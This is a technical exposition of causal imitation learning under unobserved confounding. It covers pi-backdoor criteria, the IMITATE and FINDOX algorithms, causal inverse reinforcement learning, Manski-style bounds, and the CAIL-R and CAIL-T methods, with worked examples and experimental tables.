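The solution must lie between 0 and 1, so it exists only if the logged frequency of S = 1 lies between the two interventional probabilities. For instance, there is no solution if the expert achieves S = 1 in 90 per cent of cases and each fixed action yields it in only 50 per cent.

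Zhang and colleagues generated 100,000 random binary models of this chain and found that about half were practically imitable. The fraction is probably lower for real experts, because the "expert" in a random model may perform poorly. The more an expert gains from its private information, the less likely an imitator without that information is to match the expert by any method.

### The IMITATE algorithm

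Zhang and colleagues automate the search for a surrogate and a policy in an algorithm called IMITATE. It takes the diagram, the log's distribution and the variables that the imitator may use. It goes through the possible choices of inputs, keeping those for which the reward distribution would be identifiable if the log included rewards. For each choice, it lists the surrogates that contain no unnecessary variables, and checks whether the policy's effect on each surrogate is identifiable. If so, it tries to solve

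P(s | do(π)) = P(s)

for π, and it returns the first solution it finds.

Any policy that IMITATE returns matches the expert's reward distribution, provided the diagram is right and the log's distribution is known exactly. If it returns nothing, imitation may still be possible, because Zhang and colleagues do not prove that the algorithm finds every solution.

Solving the equation directly is impractical if W is an image, for example, because the front-door formula sums over every possible image. But P(s | do(π)) is identifiable, so every model that matches the diagram and reproduces the log gives the same value for it. One can therefore fit any such model, even one whose hidden variables are nothing like the real ones, and test policies in it.

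In their digit experiment, X, S and Y were binary, but W was a 784-pixel image of a handwritten 0 or 1. They fitted the model with generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network generates samples and another learns to distinguish them from real data. The resulting policy had an L1 error of 0.0634, compared with 0.1900 for copying the expert's action frequencies. They discarded 3 of the 16 runs because the image-generating network had collapsed.

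The method can also come close when an exact match is impossible. In 100 random binary models that were practically imitable, the average difference between the expert's and the imitator's expected rewards was 0.003. In 100 models that were not, it was about 0.021. These errors are small, but they come from random models, where the expert's private information may add little to the reward.

### Independences that hold only some of the time

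An ordinary diagram includes an arrow if one variable ever influences another. Jamshidi and colleagues also record when that influence is absent. In their driving example, the log omits the speed limit, which affects both the driver's speed (the action) and the reward. In heavy traffic, the driver's speed doesn't depend on the limit, so they label the arrow from the limit to the action as absent under that condition.

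This is known as context-specific independence. "Context" here means the value of a variable such as traffic, not private information that stays fixed for an episode.

With such labels, one can run the π-backdoor test separately for each value of the labelling variables, after deleting the arrows that disappear at that value. The expert's performance is imitable only if the test passes every time. Passing every time is also sufficient if no other variable has an arrow into the labelling variables. The imitator then looks up their current value and copies what the expert did under that value.

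In the driving example, the test passes for heavy traffic and fails for light traffic, so there is no overall guarantee. One could still deploy the imitator in heavy traffic only. Suppose instead that the limit affects the driver only in light traffic and affects the reward only in heavy traffic. The ordinary test would still fail, because the graph contains both arrows on the path from the action through the limit to the reward. But the two arrows are never active in the same traffic condition, and copying the driver's behaviour separately in light and heavy traffic matches the driver's performance.

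The computation required can grow exponentially with the number of labelling variables. Three binary variables require up to eight tests, and each further one can double that number. Jamshidi and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide every case in time polynomial in the size of the diagram.

The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a diagram. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause in a list. In the diagram, a chain of arrows, one for each clause, completes a backdoor path between the action and the reward. An arrow disappears under any assignment that breaks its clause, so the whole path is open only under an assignment that satisfies every clause. The expert's performance is therefore imitable exactly when no such assignment exists, which means a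 fast test for imitability would also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

Problems with only a few labels are still manageable. Jamshidi and colleagues found that, in random diagrams with hundreds of variables, three labelling variables considerably increased the share of imitable cases. However, they gave each possible label a 50 per cent chance of applying, which may assume more labels than one would know for a real system.

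Labels can also make a surrogate usable. In another of their examples, a company sets its prices according to demand. Demand also affects sales, but the log omits it. Profit depends on price only through sales, so sales are a surrogate, but the effect of price on sales isn't identifiable from the ordinary diagram. During a recession, the company stops adjusting its prices to demand, so the data from that period show how sales respond to price. The imitator can use that response to solve for a policy.

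Their formula applies the recession's sales response to good times too. This is valid only if a recession affects sales solely through the company's prices, which is hard to believe. In a synthetic test of a more general model, the expert earned 1.367, their algorithm earned 1.358, and two versions of cloning each earned about 1.19. The algorithm was given the correct diagram and labels, so the result shows how much that knowledge helps when it is available.

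### Where the diagram comes from

All of these methods require the diagram in advance, as Tagor and colleagues acknowledge about their own, and it often can't be inferred from the log. In the highway example, the test's outcome depends on whether the diagram has an arrow from the tail light to the reward. Neither variable is in the log, so the log looks the same with or without the arrow. Someone who knows enough about driving has to say whether the tail light affects the reward.

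Anyone who clones an expert from all the recorded variables and expects equal performance is assuming that those variables form a π-backdoor set, even if they never draw a diagram. Drawing one at least makes the assumption visible, so that a driver or a physician can object to it.

The test also doesn't require the user to know the strength of any influence or the formula for the reward, only which variables the reward might depend on. Extra arrows in the diagram don't invalidate a pass, because an arrow means only that one variable may influence another. If a set blocks every backdoor path in a diagram with too many arrows, it also does so in the true diagram, which has fewer. A cautious user can therefore draw every arrow they can't rule out, though the test will then fail more often.

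If the direction of an arrow is in doubt, one can draw a diagram for each possibility and look for a set that passes in all of them. Data can sometimes narrow the choice, since a missing arrow between recorded variables may imply an independence that doesn't hold in the log. No such check is available for the tail light, so the arrow from the light to the reward should stay in the diagram unless there is good reason to think the light doesn't affect the reward. The best remedy is probably a camera that can see the light.

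## Testing a sequence of decisions

Physicians usually see a patient more than once, and drivers act many times a minute. Applying the single-action test to each action in turn can give the wrong answer in these settings, because the test assumes that everything after the action goes on as it did in the log, including the expert's later choices. An imitator that takes over the whole episode replaces those choices too.

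Suppose a physician judges by eye whether a patient is frail (U) and writes a provisional dose (X₁) to match. The dose goes into the chart (W), and at the next visit the physician prescribes whatever the chart shows (X₂). Between the visits, a blood test reveals the patient's kidney function (Z), which depends on frailty. The patient recovers (Y = 1) if the prescribed dose suits their kidneys. To keep the arithmetic simple, let U be a fair coin, and let

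Z = U, X₁ = U, W = X₁, X₂ = W, Y = ¬(X₂ ⊕ Z).

The physician's patients always recover. The log omits frailty.

X₁ fails when tested alone. The path X₁ ← U → Z → Y stays open because the blood test arrives too late for the imitator to use it. X₂ passes with any one or more of W, X₁ and Z as input. The imitator can safely take over both decisions, although a developer would conclude the opposite from these separate results. It may write any provisional dose, as long as it then copies P(x₂ | z), which always suits the kidneys. If it copied P(x₂ | w) instead, it would use the same input as the physician, but the chart would now contain the imitator's guess, and only half the patients would recover.

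In *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) extend the π-backdoor test to sequences of decisions. This example is based on one of their diagrams.

### Why the ordinary sequential criterion is not enough

Judea Pearl and James Robins had already extended the backdoor criterion to several actions, in order to estimate the effect of a plan. Kumor and colleagues show that their version doesn't guarantee imitation. The counterexample has two hidden fair coins, U₁ and U₂, and a variable Z recorded between the two actions:

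X₁ = U₁, Z = U₁ ⊕ U₂, X₂ = Z, Y = ¬(X₁ ⊕ X₂ ⊕ U₂).

As in the single-action version of this model, the coins cancel when the expert acts, and the reward is always 1.

To test X₁, the ordinary criterion deletes the arrows out of X₁ and the arrows into X₂. The only path left between X₁ and Y is X₁ ← U₁ → Z ← U₂ → Y, which is closed because Z is a collider. X₂ passes with Z as its input. An ordinary sequential backdoor therefore exists, in which X₁ has no inputs and X₂ has Z.

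An imitator that uses these inputs tosses a coin for X₁ and then sets X₂ = Z. Its reward is

¬(X₁ ⊕ U₁ ⊕ U₂ ⊕ U₂) = ¬(X₁ ⊕ U₁),

which averages 0.5. No other rule does better, because when the imitator picks X₂ it knows only Z and its own X₁, and these carry no information about U₂.

The ordinary criterion tests a diagram with the arrows into X₂ deleted. This makes sense for a plan that fixes both actions in advance, since X₂ then responds to nothing. But the imitator chooses X₂ in response to Z, so U₁ still affects the reward along the path U₁ → Z → X₂ → Y, which that diagram omits.

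### The sequential π-backdoor

The criterion of Kumor and colleagues puts the route back. For each action Xᵢ, pick a set Zᵢ of variables recorded before it. Then start from the last action and work backwards, doing the following for each Xᵢ:

1. Redraw the diagram with the imitator in charge of every later action. That means deleting all the arrows into each later action Xⱼ and drawing arrows into it from the variables in Zⱼ.
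2. Look for a chain of arrows from Xᵢ to the reward in the redrawn diagram. If there is none, Xᵢ passes.
3. If there is one, delete the arrows out of Xᵢ and check whether Zᵢ blocks every remaining path between Xᵢ and Y. If so, Xᵢ passes.

When every action passes the test, the sets Zᵢ form a sequential π-backdoor. The imitator then matches the expert's reward distribution by choosing each action xᵢ with probability P(xᵢ | zᵢ).

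The proof replaces the expert with the imitator one action at a time, starting with the last. By the single-action theorem, this first replacement leaves the reward distribution unchanged. The redrawn diagram describes the new system, in which the expert takes every action but the last. The same theorem then applies to the next-to-last action, and so on back to the first. The frequencies P(xᵢ | zᵢ) from the original log remain correct throughout, because changing a later action can't affect anything that came before it.

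The two-coin example has no sequential π-backdoor. X₂ needs Z as an input, because otherwise the path X₂ ← Z ← U₂ → Y stays open. But if X₂ uses Z, the redrawn diagram contains the open path X₁ ← U₁ → Z → X₂ → Y, and nothing recorded before X₁ can block it.

The dosing example passes because the later action prevents the earlier one from affecting the reward. Once X₂ depends only on the blood test, the provisional dose affects only the chart, which affects nothing else, so X₁ passes at step 2. This requires that the provisional dose have no direct effect on the patient. If the patient started taking it at once, there would be an arrow from X₁ to Y, the path through frailty would matter again, and the sequence would fail.

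### Finding the sets with FINDOX

The inputs chosen for one action affect whether earlier actions pass the test, so one can't choose each action's inputs separately. Trying every combination is impractical because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Kumor and colleagues give an algorithm, FINDOX, that avoids this exhaustive search.

FINDOX goes through the recorded variables from last to first and builds up a collection. An action can join if the variables recorded before it are enough to block its backdoor paths. Any variable can join if everything it directly influences is already in the collection, provided the imitator can still find valid inputs for the later action that will cut it off from the reward. In the dosing example, where the order is X₁, Z, W, X₂, Y, the algorithm does the following:

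- It skips Y, which is not an action and influences nothing.
- It adds X₂. The chart W is the only cause of X₂, and the imitator can see it in time. If the algorithm stopped here, the input for X₂ would be W.
- It adds W, which influences only X₂. The only cause of W is X₁, so the input for X₂ would now be X₁.
- It skips Z, which influences the reward directly.
- It adds X₁, which influences only W. X₁ shares a hidden cause with Z, but Z is available before X₂, so X₂ can use Z as its input.

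Both actions are now in the collection, so a sequential π-backdoor exists. The inputs come from the smallest set of recorded variables that separates the collection from everything else, plus any actions that still affect the reward. Each action uses the members of this combined set that precede it. Here, X₁ has no inputs and X₂ uses only the blood test.

If the blood test came back after the second visit, the last step would fail, and FINDOX would return a collection containing X₂ but not X₁. This result is still useful because the collection always contains the largest set of actions that the imitator can take over with a guarantee. The physician could keep writing the provisional dose and leave the second prescription to the imitator.

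The algorithm repeats its pass through the variables until the collection stops growing. Every pass but the last adds at least one variable, so the number of passes is at most one more than the number of variables, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

### What a failed test means

Kumor and colleagues prove that their criterion is complete. If no sequential π-backdoor exists, the expert's performance is not imitable, meaning that no method can guarantee matching it from the diagram alone. As with a single action, the proof constructs a model that fits the diagram but in which the imitator performs worse than the expert.

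One of their constructions is a guessing game. Two boxes each hold a hidden coin. The expert knows which box is about to open and names it (X₁). The box opens, revealing its number (Z) and its coin (W). The expert then calls heads or tails (X₂), and wins if the call matches the coin in the box named at the start. The expert always wins by calling the side the revealed coin shows. The imitator has to name a box without knowing which will open. Half the time it names the one that opens and can win the same way. Otherwise it must guess a coin it can't see, so it wins at most 75 per cent of games overall. If the box opened before the imitator had to name one, the imitator could match the expert, so whether imitation can succeed depends on the order of events as well as the arrows in the causal diagram.

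A particular log may still allow success, as it can for a single action.

### How much the choice of inputs matters

Kumor and colleagues compared ways of choosing inputs by drawing 10,000 random models from each of four two-action diagrams and cloning the expert in each model. The table shows the average gap between the expert's and the imitator's expected reward, in percentage points.

| Diagram | Sequential π-backdoor | Single-action π-backdoor | Recorded inputs of the expert | All recorded variables |
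|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recorded variable does harm | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| The imitator needs a variable that the expert ignored | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| The variable needed arrives after X₁ | 0.04 | Test fails | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Imitation is impossible to guarantee | Test fails | Test fails | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Gaps of about 0.05 are sampling noise. Using every recorded variable, which Kumor and colleagues describe as the most common practice, fails on the first and third diagrams even though correct inputs exist. Restricting the imitator to the expert's own inputs fails on the second and third. On the fourth diagram, someone using either method would get no sign that anything is wrong.

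The gaps are small, though, as is usual with random models. The two-coin example is at the other extreme, with a gap of 50 points. A real expert who relies heavily on private information is probably somewhere in between.

### Doing better than the expert

Once the inputs are known, ordinary supervised learning can estimate P(xᵢ | zᵢ). This method, causal behavioural cloning, is limited by the expert's performance. *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows how an imitator can outperform the expert, given some knowledge of the reward's form.

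In the paper's simplest example, the driver has no private information. The driver chooses at random whether to accelerate (X = 1) or not (X = 0), and the reward is 1 if X differs from a recorded traffic variable Z and 0 otherwise. The driver earns 0.5 on average, and so does a policy that clones the driver's behavior. An imitator that also knows that accelerating raises the reward when Z = 0 and lowers it when Z = 1 can find the rule X = ¬Z, which earns 1, even if it doesn't know the size of these effects.

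When there are confounders, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can fail as badly as cloning. Ruan and colleagues therefore set up a game between the imitator and an adversary. The imitator picks a policy, and the adversary picks a model that fits the diagram, the log and the assumed form of the reward, trying to make the expert's lead over the imitator as large as possible. If the imitator can keep that lead at or below zero, its policy is at least as good as the expert's in every such model.

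Searching over all possible models would be hopeless, but a sequential π-backdoor makes it unnecessary. Take two actions where X₁ needs no inputs and X₂ needs Z₂. For any policy that uses these inputs, the frequency of each combination of values is

ρ_π(x₁, z₂, x₂) = π₁(x₁) P(z₂ | x₁) π₂(x₂ | z₂),

and everything in this formula comes from either the policy or the log. If ρ is the corresponding frequency in the expert's log, the game reduces to

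min over π, max over r, of Σ r(x₁, z₂, x₂) [ρ(x₁, z₂, x₂) − ρ_π(x₁, z₂, x₂)],

where r is any reward function of the assumed form. Existing algorithms can solve this.

The π-backdoor must be minimal, meaning that removing any input would break the criterion. An unnecessary input may be harmless when the imitator copies the expert, yet make it impossible to calculate what a different policy would do. Ruan and colleagues give an example in which removing one unnecessary input for X₁ makes the formula valid again.

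Causal MWAL and Causal GAIL are adaptations of existing algorithms. Causal MWAL assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and adjusts the weights during training. Causal GAIL allows almost any reward. It trains a neural network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the imitator's, while the imitator learns to make the two indistinguishable.

In a synthetic two-action problem, the causal version of inverse reinforcement learning beat the expert, causal cloning matched the expert, and the ordinary versions of both methods did worse than the expert. The ranking was similar in a driving problem with real car speeds and a constructed reward. In that problem, the imitator was also given information that the expected reward was monotone, meaning it never switched between rising and falling. These gains depend on the extra information being true.

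The approach also covers some diagrams that have no sequential π-backdoor. It applies whenever the effect of each policy would be identifiable if someone recorded the reward, as in the front-door diagram. The imitator then has to solve the game to find out whether it can close the gap.

### Tasks with a thousand steps

Long tasks also make the input sets slow to compute and large. On a diagram with 2,000 steps, the computation took Tagor and colleagues over four hours, and the sets grow with every step. They therefore run FINDOX on a short stretch of the task and reuse the result as a sliding window, which takes a few seconds. They prove that this is valid if the causal structure repeats at every step and no relevant influence reaches back further than the window, including indirect influence through chains of hidden causes. A hidden goal that lasts for the whole episode would violate the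 second condition.

Small errors also accumulate. A cloned policy drifts into situations that the expert never met, where it has no logged actions to copy. Giving the policy the correct inputs doesn't prevent this. Causal cloning reached 89 per cent of the expert's success rate in the four-legged robot's medium maze, but only 71 per cent in a larger one.

Tagor and colleagues therefore combine the correct inputs with two methods that let the imitator practise. Causal SQIL assigns a reward of 1 to every step in the expert's log and 0 to every step the imitator takes, then applies reinforcement learning. Actions that lead back towards the expert's usual behaviour gain a high value, so the imitator learns to recover from its mistakes. Causal IQ-Learn fits a value function under which the expert's actions look near-optimal. This function implies a reward, so the rewards don't have to be fixed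 in advance.

They tested both in the windy mazes and in two mazes for a simulated humanoid with 21 controllable joint movements. In the humanoid mazes, hidden tremors push the robot about and disturb a vibration sensor, and the imitator can't see how fast the robot's centre of mass is moving. The causal methods don't use the compass or vibration sensor. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached the goal after the distribution of the disturbances changed.

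| Maze | Expert | Causal cloning | Causal GAIL | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Best method using all sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, medium | 87.6 | 77.9 | 74.1 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 0.0 |
| Four-legged, large | 55.9 | 39.8 | 7.3 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 24.7 | 19.1 | 5.4 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Causal GAIL does badly in the larger mazes because the imitator has to find a complete route by chance before it gets useful feedback about the later parts. The last row is weak evidence about any method, since the expert nearly always failed and most imitators had only 100 test runs. Elsewhere, the new methods do clearly better than causal cloning, but they also had two million steps of practice in the simulator, whereas cloning used only the log. The cloning column is the relevant one for a hospital that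 can't let a system practise on patients.

The zeros also come from a severe test, in which the compass was disturbed at full strength. When Tagor and colleagues reduced the disturbance to 15 per cent of full strength, SQIL with all sensors succeeded in 80.2 per cent of runs in the medium maze, against 86.5 per cent for Causal SQIL. At 50 per cent strength, the success rates were 0 and 87.8 per cent. A slightly unreliable sensor may therefore be worth keeping in an easy task, but in the large maze even 15 per cent strength left every method that used all sensors far behind.

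Tagor and colleagues use a small example to show why many methods designed to withstand changed conditions still need causal inputs. A traveller chooses between an exposed route, which succeeds only in calm weather, and a sheltered route, which succeeds three times in four whatever the weather. The wind blows a quarter of the time, so the routes are equally good, and the expert takes whichever one it is facing. The imitator can't see which way the expert faces, but it has a compass that the wind deflects.

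Following the compass is the best single prediction of the expert's choice. That policy succeeds 69 per cent of the time in the original weather, not far below the expert's 75. If the wind starts blowing three-quarters of the time, the policy's success rate falls to 40 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for the expert and for an imitator that copies the expert's frequencies without the compass. Many robust methods give some logged situations more weight than others. This can't help here, because following the compass is the best prediction in every situation, and therefore under any weighting.

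### Why the learned reward is not the expert's

Several of these methods learn or assign a reward, which may not represent the expert's goal. In Causal SQIL it does not, since the reward only records whose behaviour a step came from. Every expert step gets a 1, even if it was a mistake.

In the worst-case game, the adversary's choice of reward depends on the imitator as much as on the expert. Suppose each round is a single choice between actions 0 and 1, made with no inputs, and the adversary may assign each action any reward from 0 to 1. The expert chooses action 1 in 80 per cent of rounds. If the imitator chooses it in 60 per cent, the adversary does best by rewarding only action 1, which gives the expert a lead of 0.2. If the imitator chooses it in 90 per cent, the adversary does best by rewarding only action 0, which gives the expert a lead of 0.1. If the imitator also chooses it in 80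 per cent, every reward gives a lead of zero, so the adversary has no reason to prefer one.

Causal IQ-Learn comes closer, since its reward must be consistent with the expert's behaviour. But adding the same amount to the value of every action in a given situation changes the implied reward without changing which actions look best. We have to choose between such rewards to infer what the expert wanted, though not to match the expert's behaviour.

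## Private information that is new at every step of a Markov process

When the expert's private information is new at every step, a log can be confounded even if the past adds nothing to predictions from the current state, as in the repeated coin game. Passing that check therefore does not justify reading the transition probabilities off the log. Assuming a standard Markov decision process takes less effort than drawing a causal diagram of the whole task, but *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that work in this framework generally assumes from the start that there is no confounding.

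Suppose a sailor feels each gust of wind before moving the rudder. The log records the boat's position and the rudder's angle, but not the gusts, which affect both the rudder's angle and the boat's next position. If the gusts are so brief that each is independent of the one before, they are an example of what *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (2022) calls "memoryless unmeasured confounding".

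### Two meanings of "Markov"

"Markov" can describe the process in the log, where the expert acts, or the process that results when an imitator acts on the state alone. With fresh noise both have the Markov property, because the current state separates the past from the future in both diagrams. But their transition probabilities can differ:

T_log(s, x, s′) = P(s′ | s, x) = Σᵤ P(s′ | s, x, u) P(u | s, x)

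T(s, x, s′) = P(s′ | s, do(x)) = Σᵤ P(s′ | s, x, u) P(u)

The first formula averages over the gusts in which the sailor chose this rudder position, and the second averages over all gusts.

In the toy store example of Bareinboim and colleagues, the logged transitions are misleading, as are the logged profits. After a day with empty shelves and no order, the stock is full 10 per cent of the time in the log, but it would be full 82 per cent of the time if someone imposed "no order".

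Planning methods rely on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that the equation must use the interventional transition probabilities. The Markov property justifies the form of the equation but doesn't supply those probabilities.

### Causal consistency

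In *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Ruan and colleagues name the missing assumption causal consistency. It holds if, at every step,

P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, do(xₜ)) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, xₜ) and P(yₜ | sₜ, do(xₜ)) = P(yₜ | sₜ, xₜ).

The do-calculus rule for exchanging seeing and setting gives both equalities if no hidden variable reaches the action.

Standard proofs that imitation works use both equalities. Let ρ(s) be the expert's discounted number of visits to state s, where a visit t steps after the start counts γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1. Let ρ_π(s) be the same quantity for an imitator with policy π. If R(s, x) is the average reward for action x in state s, the expert's lead over the imitator is

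Σ R(s, x) [P(x | s) ρ(s) − π(x | s) ρ_π(s)],

summed over all states and actions. An imitator that copies P(x | s) visits each state as often as the expert did, so the bracket is zero and the reward doesn't matter.

The claim about equal visits requires T = T_log, since otherwise the same choices can lead to different states. Multiplying both terms by the same R requires that an action give the imitator the same reward it gave the expert. The coin game violates only the second requirement.

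Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, correct the rewards using proxies, which are recorded variables that carry noisy information about the hidden context. They don't correct the transition model, which is still T_log, averaged over the contexts in which the expert took each action. Plans for a different policy can therefore still go wrong if the context also affects the next state.

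### Bounds on what the log leaves open

The log still says something about T. Imagine setting the action to x in state s, and divide the cases by what the expert would have done:

T(s, x, s′) = P(x | s) T_log(s, x, s′) + [1 − P(x | s)] q

When the expert would have chosen x anyway, setting it changes nothing, so the logged frequency applies. In the remaining cases the log shows what followed some other action, so it contains no information about q, the probability that x would have led to s′. Since q lies between 0 and 1,

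P(x | s) T_log(s, x, s′) ≤ T(s, x, s′) ≤ P(x | s) T_log(s, x, s′) + 1 − P(x | s).

Suppose the expert takes x in state s 70 per cent of the time, and s′ follows 80 per cent of those times. The lower bound is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and the upper bound is 0.56 + 0.3 = 0.86. The width of the interval, 0.3, is the share of cases in which the expert took another action, and more data won't shrink it.

The same argument bounds the average reward, provided that rewards have a known range. If they lie between 0 and 1, then

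P(x | s) R_log(s, x) ≤ R(s, x) ≤ P(x | s) R_log(s, x) + 1 − P(x | s),

where R_log is the average logged reward. When the log omits rewards, R_log is also unknown, and one has to assume a family of functions that contains it.

Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990, and *Transfer Reinforcement Learning under Unobserved Contextual Information* (2020) extends them from rewards to transition probabilities. The table shows these bounds for the toy store on days with empty shelves.

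| Action | How often the manager chose it | Logged chance of full stock next day | Bounds | Chance if someone sets the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No order | 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Order | 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.18 |

The log contains a lot of information about the manager's usual action but almost none about the rare one, which an imitator would have to try in order to improve on the manager.

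The bounds can also help check a simulator. In the 70 per cent example, a simulator that gives s′ a probability of 0.6 is compatible with the log, even though the logged frequency is 0.8. A simulator that gives it 0.9 is wrong whatever the hidden variable is, because Manski's bounds hold "under arbitrary unmeasured confounding" (*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, 2023).

That paper also notes that, in general, the bounds apply to a whole sequence of actions given only the starting observation, without conditioning on what happens along the way. If the expert takes each of ten actions in a sequence with probability 0.7, the full sequence appears in fewer than 3 per cent of episodes, so the bounds on the final outcome cover more than 97 per cent of its range. Fresh noise allows a separate bound at each step, because the next gust has the same distribution no matter who steered the boat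 to its current position.

A recorded intermediate variable can sometimes shrink the interval to a single point. *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* assumes that the log contains variables through which the action affects the reward and the next state. If conditions like those of the front-door formula also hold, one can identify the effect of the action at each step.

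### When both transitions and rewards are confounded

Ruan and colleagues prove that the bounds allow a model in which every imitator does worse than the expert. For any log distribution that gives every combination of states, actions and rewards positive probability, some model fits the diagram, reproduces that distribution and gives every state-based policy a lower expected return than the expert's from every state.

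The one-step case has a short proof. Let the reward follow the log whenever the imitator picks the action that the expert would have picked, and let it be 0 otherwise. This model reproduces the log, because in the log the expert always takes the expert's own choice. It also puts every average reward at its lower bound, so R(s, x) = P(x | s) R_log(s, x). The imitator therefore earns

Σ P(s) π(x | s) P(x | s) R_log(s, x) < Σ P(s) P(x | s) R_log(s, x),

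and the right-hand side is what the expert earns. The inequality holds because π(x | s) is never above 1 and can't equal 1 for two actions in the same state.

For example, suppose there is one state. The expert takes action A 70 per cent of the time with an average reward of 0.8, and action B 30 per cent of the time with an average reward of 0.6. The expert's overall average reward is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.56 + 0.18 = 0.74. In the worst-case model, always taking A gives 0.56 and always taking B gives 0.18. Copying the expert's frequencies gives 0.7 × 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.18, or about 0.45, so cloning does worse than always taking A, the expert's usual action.

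For longer tasks, the model also needs a bad next state. Whenever the imitator's action differs from the one the expert would have taken, the reward is 0 and the next state is the one from which the expert would earn least. The imitator then loses some immediate reward and can't make up for it later.

With a single decision, an imitator could match the expert for some logs even though the π-backdoor test failed. This theorem rules that out for the fully confounded Markov process because it applies to every log with positive probabilities.

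The imitator will not necessarily do worse than the manager in the real environment. In the toy store, copying the manager's order frequencies earns an average of 0.244 a day, while the manager earns 0.1, because the manager's hidden factor is a tendency to make stocking errors. But another model would generate the same log, and under that model the same imitator would do worse than the manager.

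Ruan and colleagues also sampled 1,000 random binary models, and the imitators fell short of the expert in all of them. This seems to confirm the theorem rather than estimate how often confounding does harm in typical cases. They describe their method as learning from constructed worst-case models, and the one example they give with full numbers specifies only the distribution of the log, which doesn't determine how well an imitator would do.

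### CAIL-R, for confounded rewards

If the private information affects the action and the reward but not the next state, then T = T_log. One can calculate where any policy would lead, and only the reward is uncertain. CAIL-R, the first of two remedies by Ruan and colleagues, assumes the lowest reward that the bounds allow. It looks for the policy that solves

min over π, max over R_log, of Σ R_log(s, x) P(x | s) [ρ(s) − π(x | s) ρ_π(s)],

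where R_log ranges over an assumed family of rewards. If the solution, the worst-case gap, is at most zero, the policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as the expert.

In practice, CAIL-R modifies GAIL, the ordinary version of Causal GAIL, by multiplying the imitator's part of the neural network's objective by P(x | s):

E[log D(s, x)] + E_π[P(x | s) log(1 − D(s, x))]

Here D is the network's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert. An action the expert took 70 per cent of the time in a given state gets a weight of 0.7, and a rare action gets a small weight because the log provides little guarantee of the reward it would bring.

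Ruan and colleagues tested this on driving. The state contained the speeds of two cars and the distance between them, and the reward combined aims such as safety, comfort and efficiency. CAIL-R consistently earned more reward than cloning and ordinary GAIL, averaged over 100 trajectories. Their example of the hidden variable is a slippery road, which fits the assumptions poorly outside a simulation. Ice changes how the car moves as well as how safe an action is, and it usually lasts more than one step.

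### Can the worst-case gap reach zero?

Doing better than GAIL doesn't show that the guarantee applies, because that depends on the gap. The following calculations are not in the paper.

With one step, ρ(s) and ρ_π(s) both equal P(s), and the gap for a given reward becomes

Σ R_log(s, x) P(x | s) P(s) [1 − π(x | s)].

No term is negative, so the gap is positive unless every action that the imitator takes with probability less than 1 earned nothing in the log. In the example with actions A and B, the smallest possible gap is 0.74 − 0.56 = 0.18, even for an imitator given R_log exactly. Some gap was unavoidable, because a one-step problem has no next state to confound and the impossibility proof already covers it.

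Longer tasks have the same problem if the family of rewards is too broad. Suppose it contains

R_log(s, x) = c / P(x | s),

with the constant c small enough to keep every reward at or below 1. The probabilities cancel. Since ρ and ρ_π each sum to 1/(1 − γ), the gap with k actions is

c Σ [ρ(s) − π(x | s) ρ_π(s)] = c(k − 1)/(1 − γ).

This is positive and doesn't depend on the policy, so no imitator can reduce the worst-case gap to zero. If the expert takes one action 70% of the time and another 30% of the time in every state, and γ is 0.9, c can be 0.3. The expert's total is then 6, and every imitator's guaranteed total is 3.

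Such a reward is plausible for an expert whose rare actions bring the highest rewards, like a surgeon who seldom operates but chooses the right patients. A constant reward of 1, which is how the coin game appears in the log, is also a problem, because the expert receives 1 at every step while the imitator is guaranteed only P(x | s).

The guarantee therefore depends on restricting the reward family. For neural networks, Ruan and colleagues derive a version of CAIL-R that starts from all real-valued rewards and penalises complicated ones. The penalty makes training practical, but it isn't evidence that the excluded or penalised rewards are false.

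When the family is narrow, an imitator can be guaranteed to do at least as well as the expert. In another binary example from the same paper, nearly all the logged reward comes from one action in one state, where it averages about 0.81. An imitator that knows this can always take that action in that state, and in the other state take whichever action more often leads back to it. With γ = 0.9, its guaranteed total is about 2.81, compared with the expert's 2.63. It makes up for its missing information by visiting the rewarding state more often. Ruan and colleagues found that CAIL-R did best in this example and that cloning and GAIL fell short of the expert.

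### CAIL-T, for confounded transitions

CAIL-T covers the opposite case, in which the private information affects the action and the next state but not the reward. The imitator now knows that an action earns it what it earned the expert, but not where the action leads. The adversary chooses both a reward from the family and transitions within the bounds:

min over π, max over R and T, of Σ R(s, x) [P(x | s) ρ(s) − π(x | s) ρ_π(s; T)]

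To find the worst transitions, the algorithm gives every next state its lowest permitted probability and adds whatever is left to the state with the lowest value. Suppose x leads to a state worth 0.8 or to one worth 0.2, and the first follows 80 per cent of the time in the log. If the expert takes x 70 per cent of the time, the good state's probability falls to 0.56 and the expected value falls from 0.68 to about 0.54. CAIL-T trains the imitator on simulated trajectories from this pessimistic model. (An imitator that can practise in the real environment sees its own transitions and doesn't need the bounds.)

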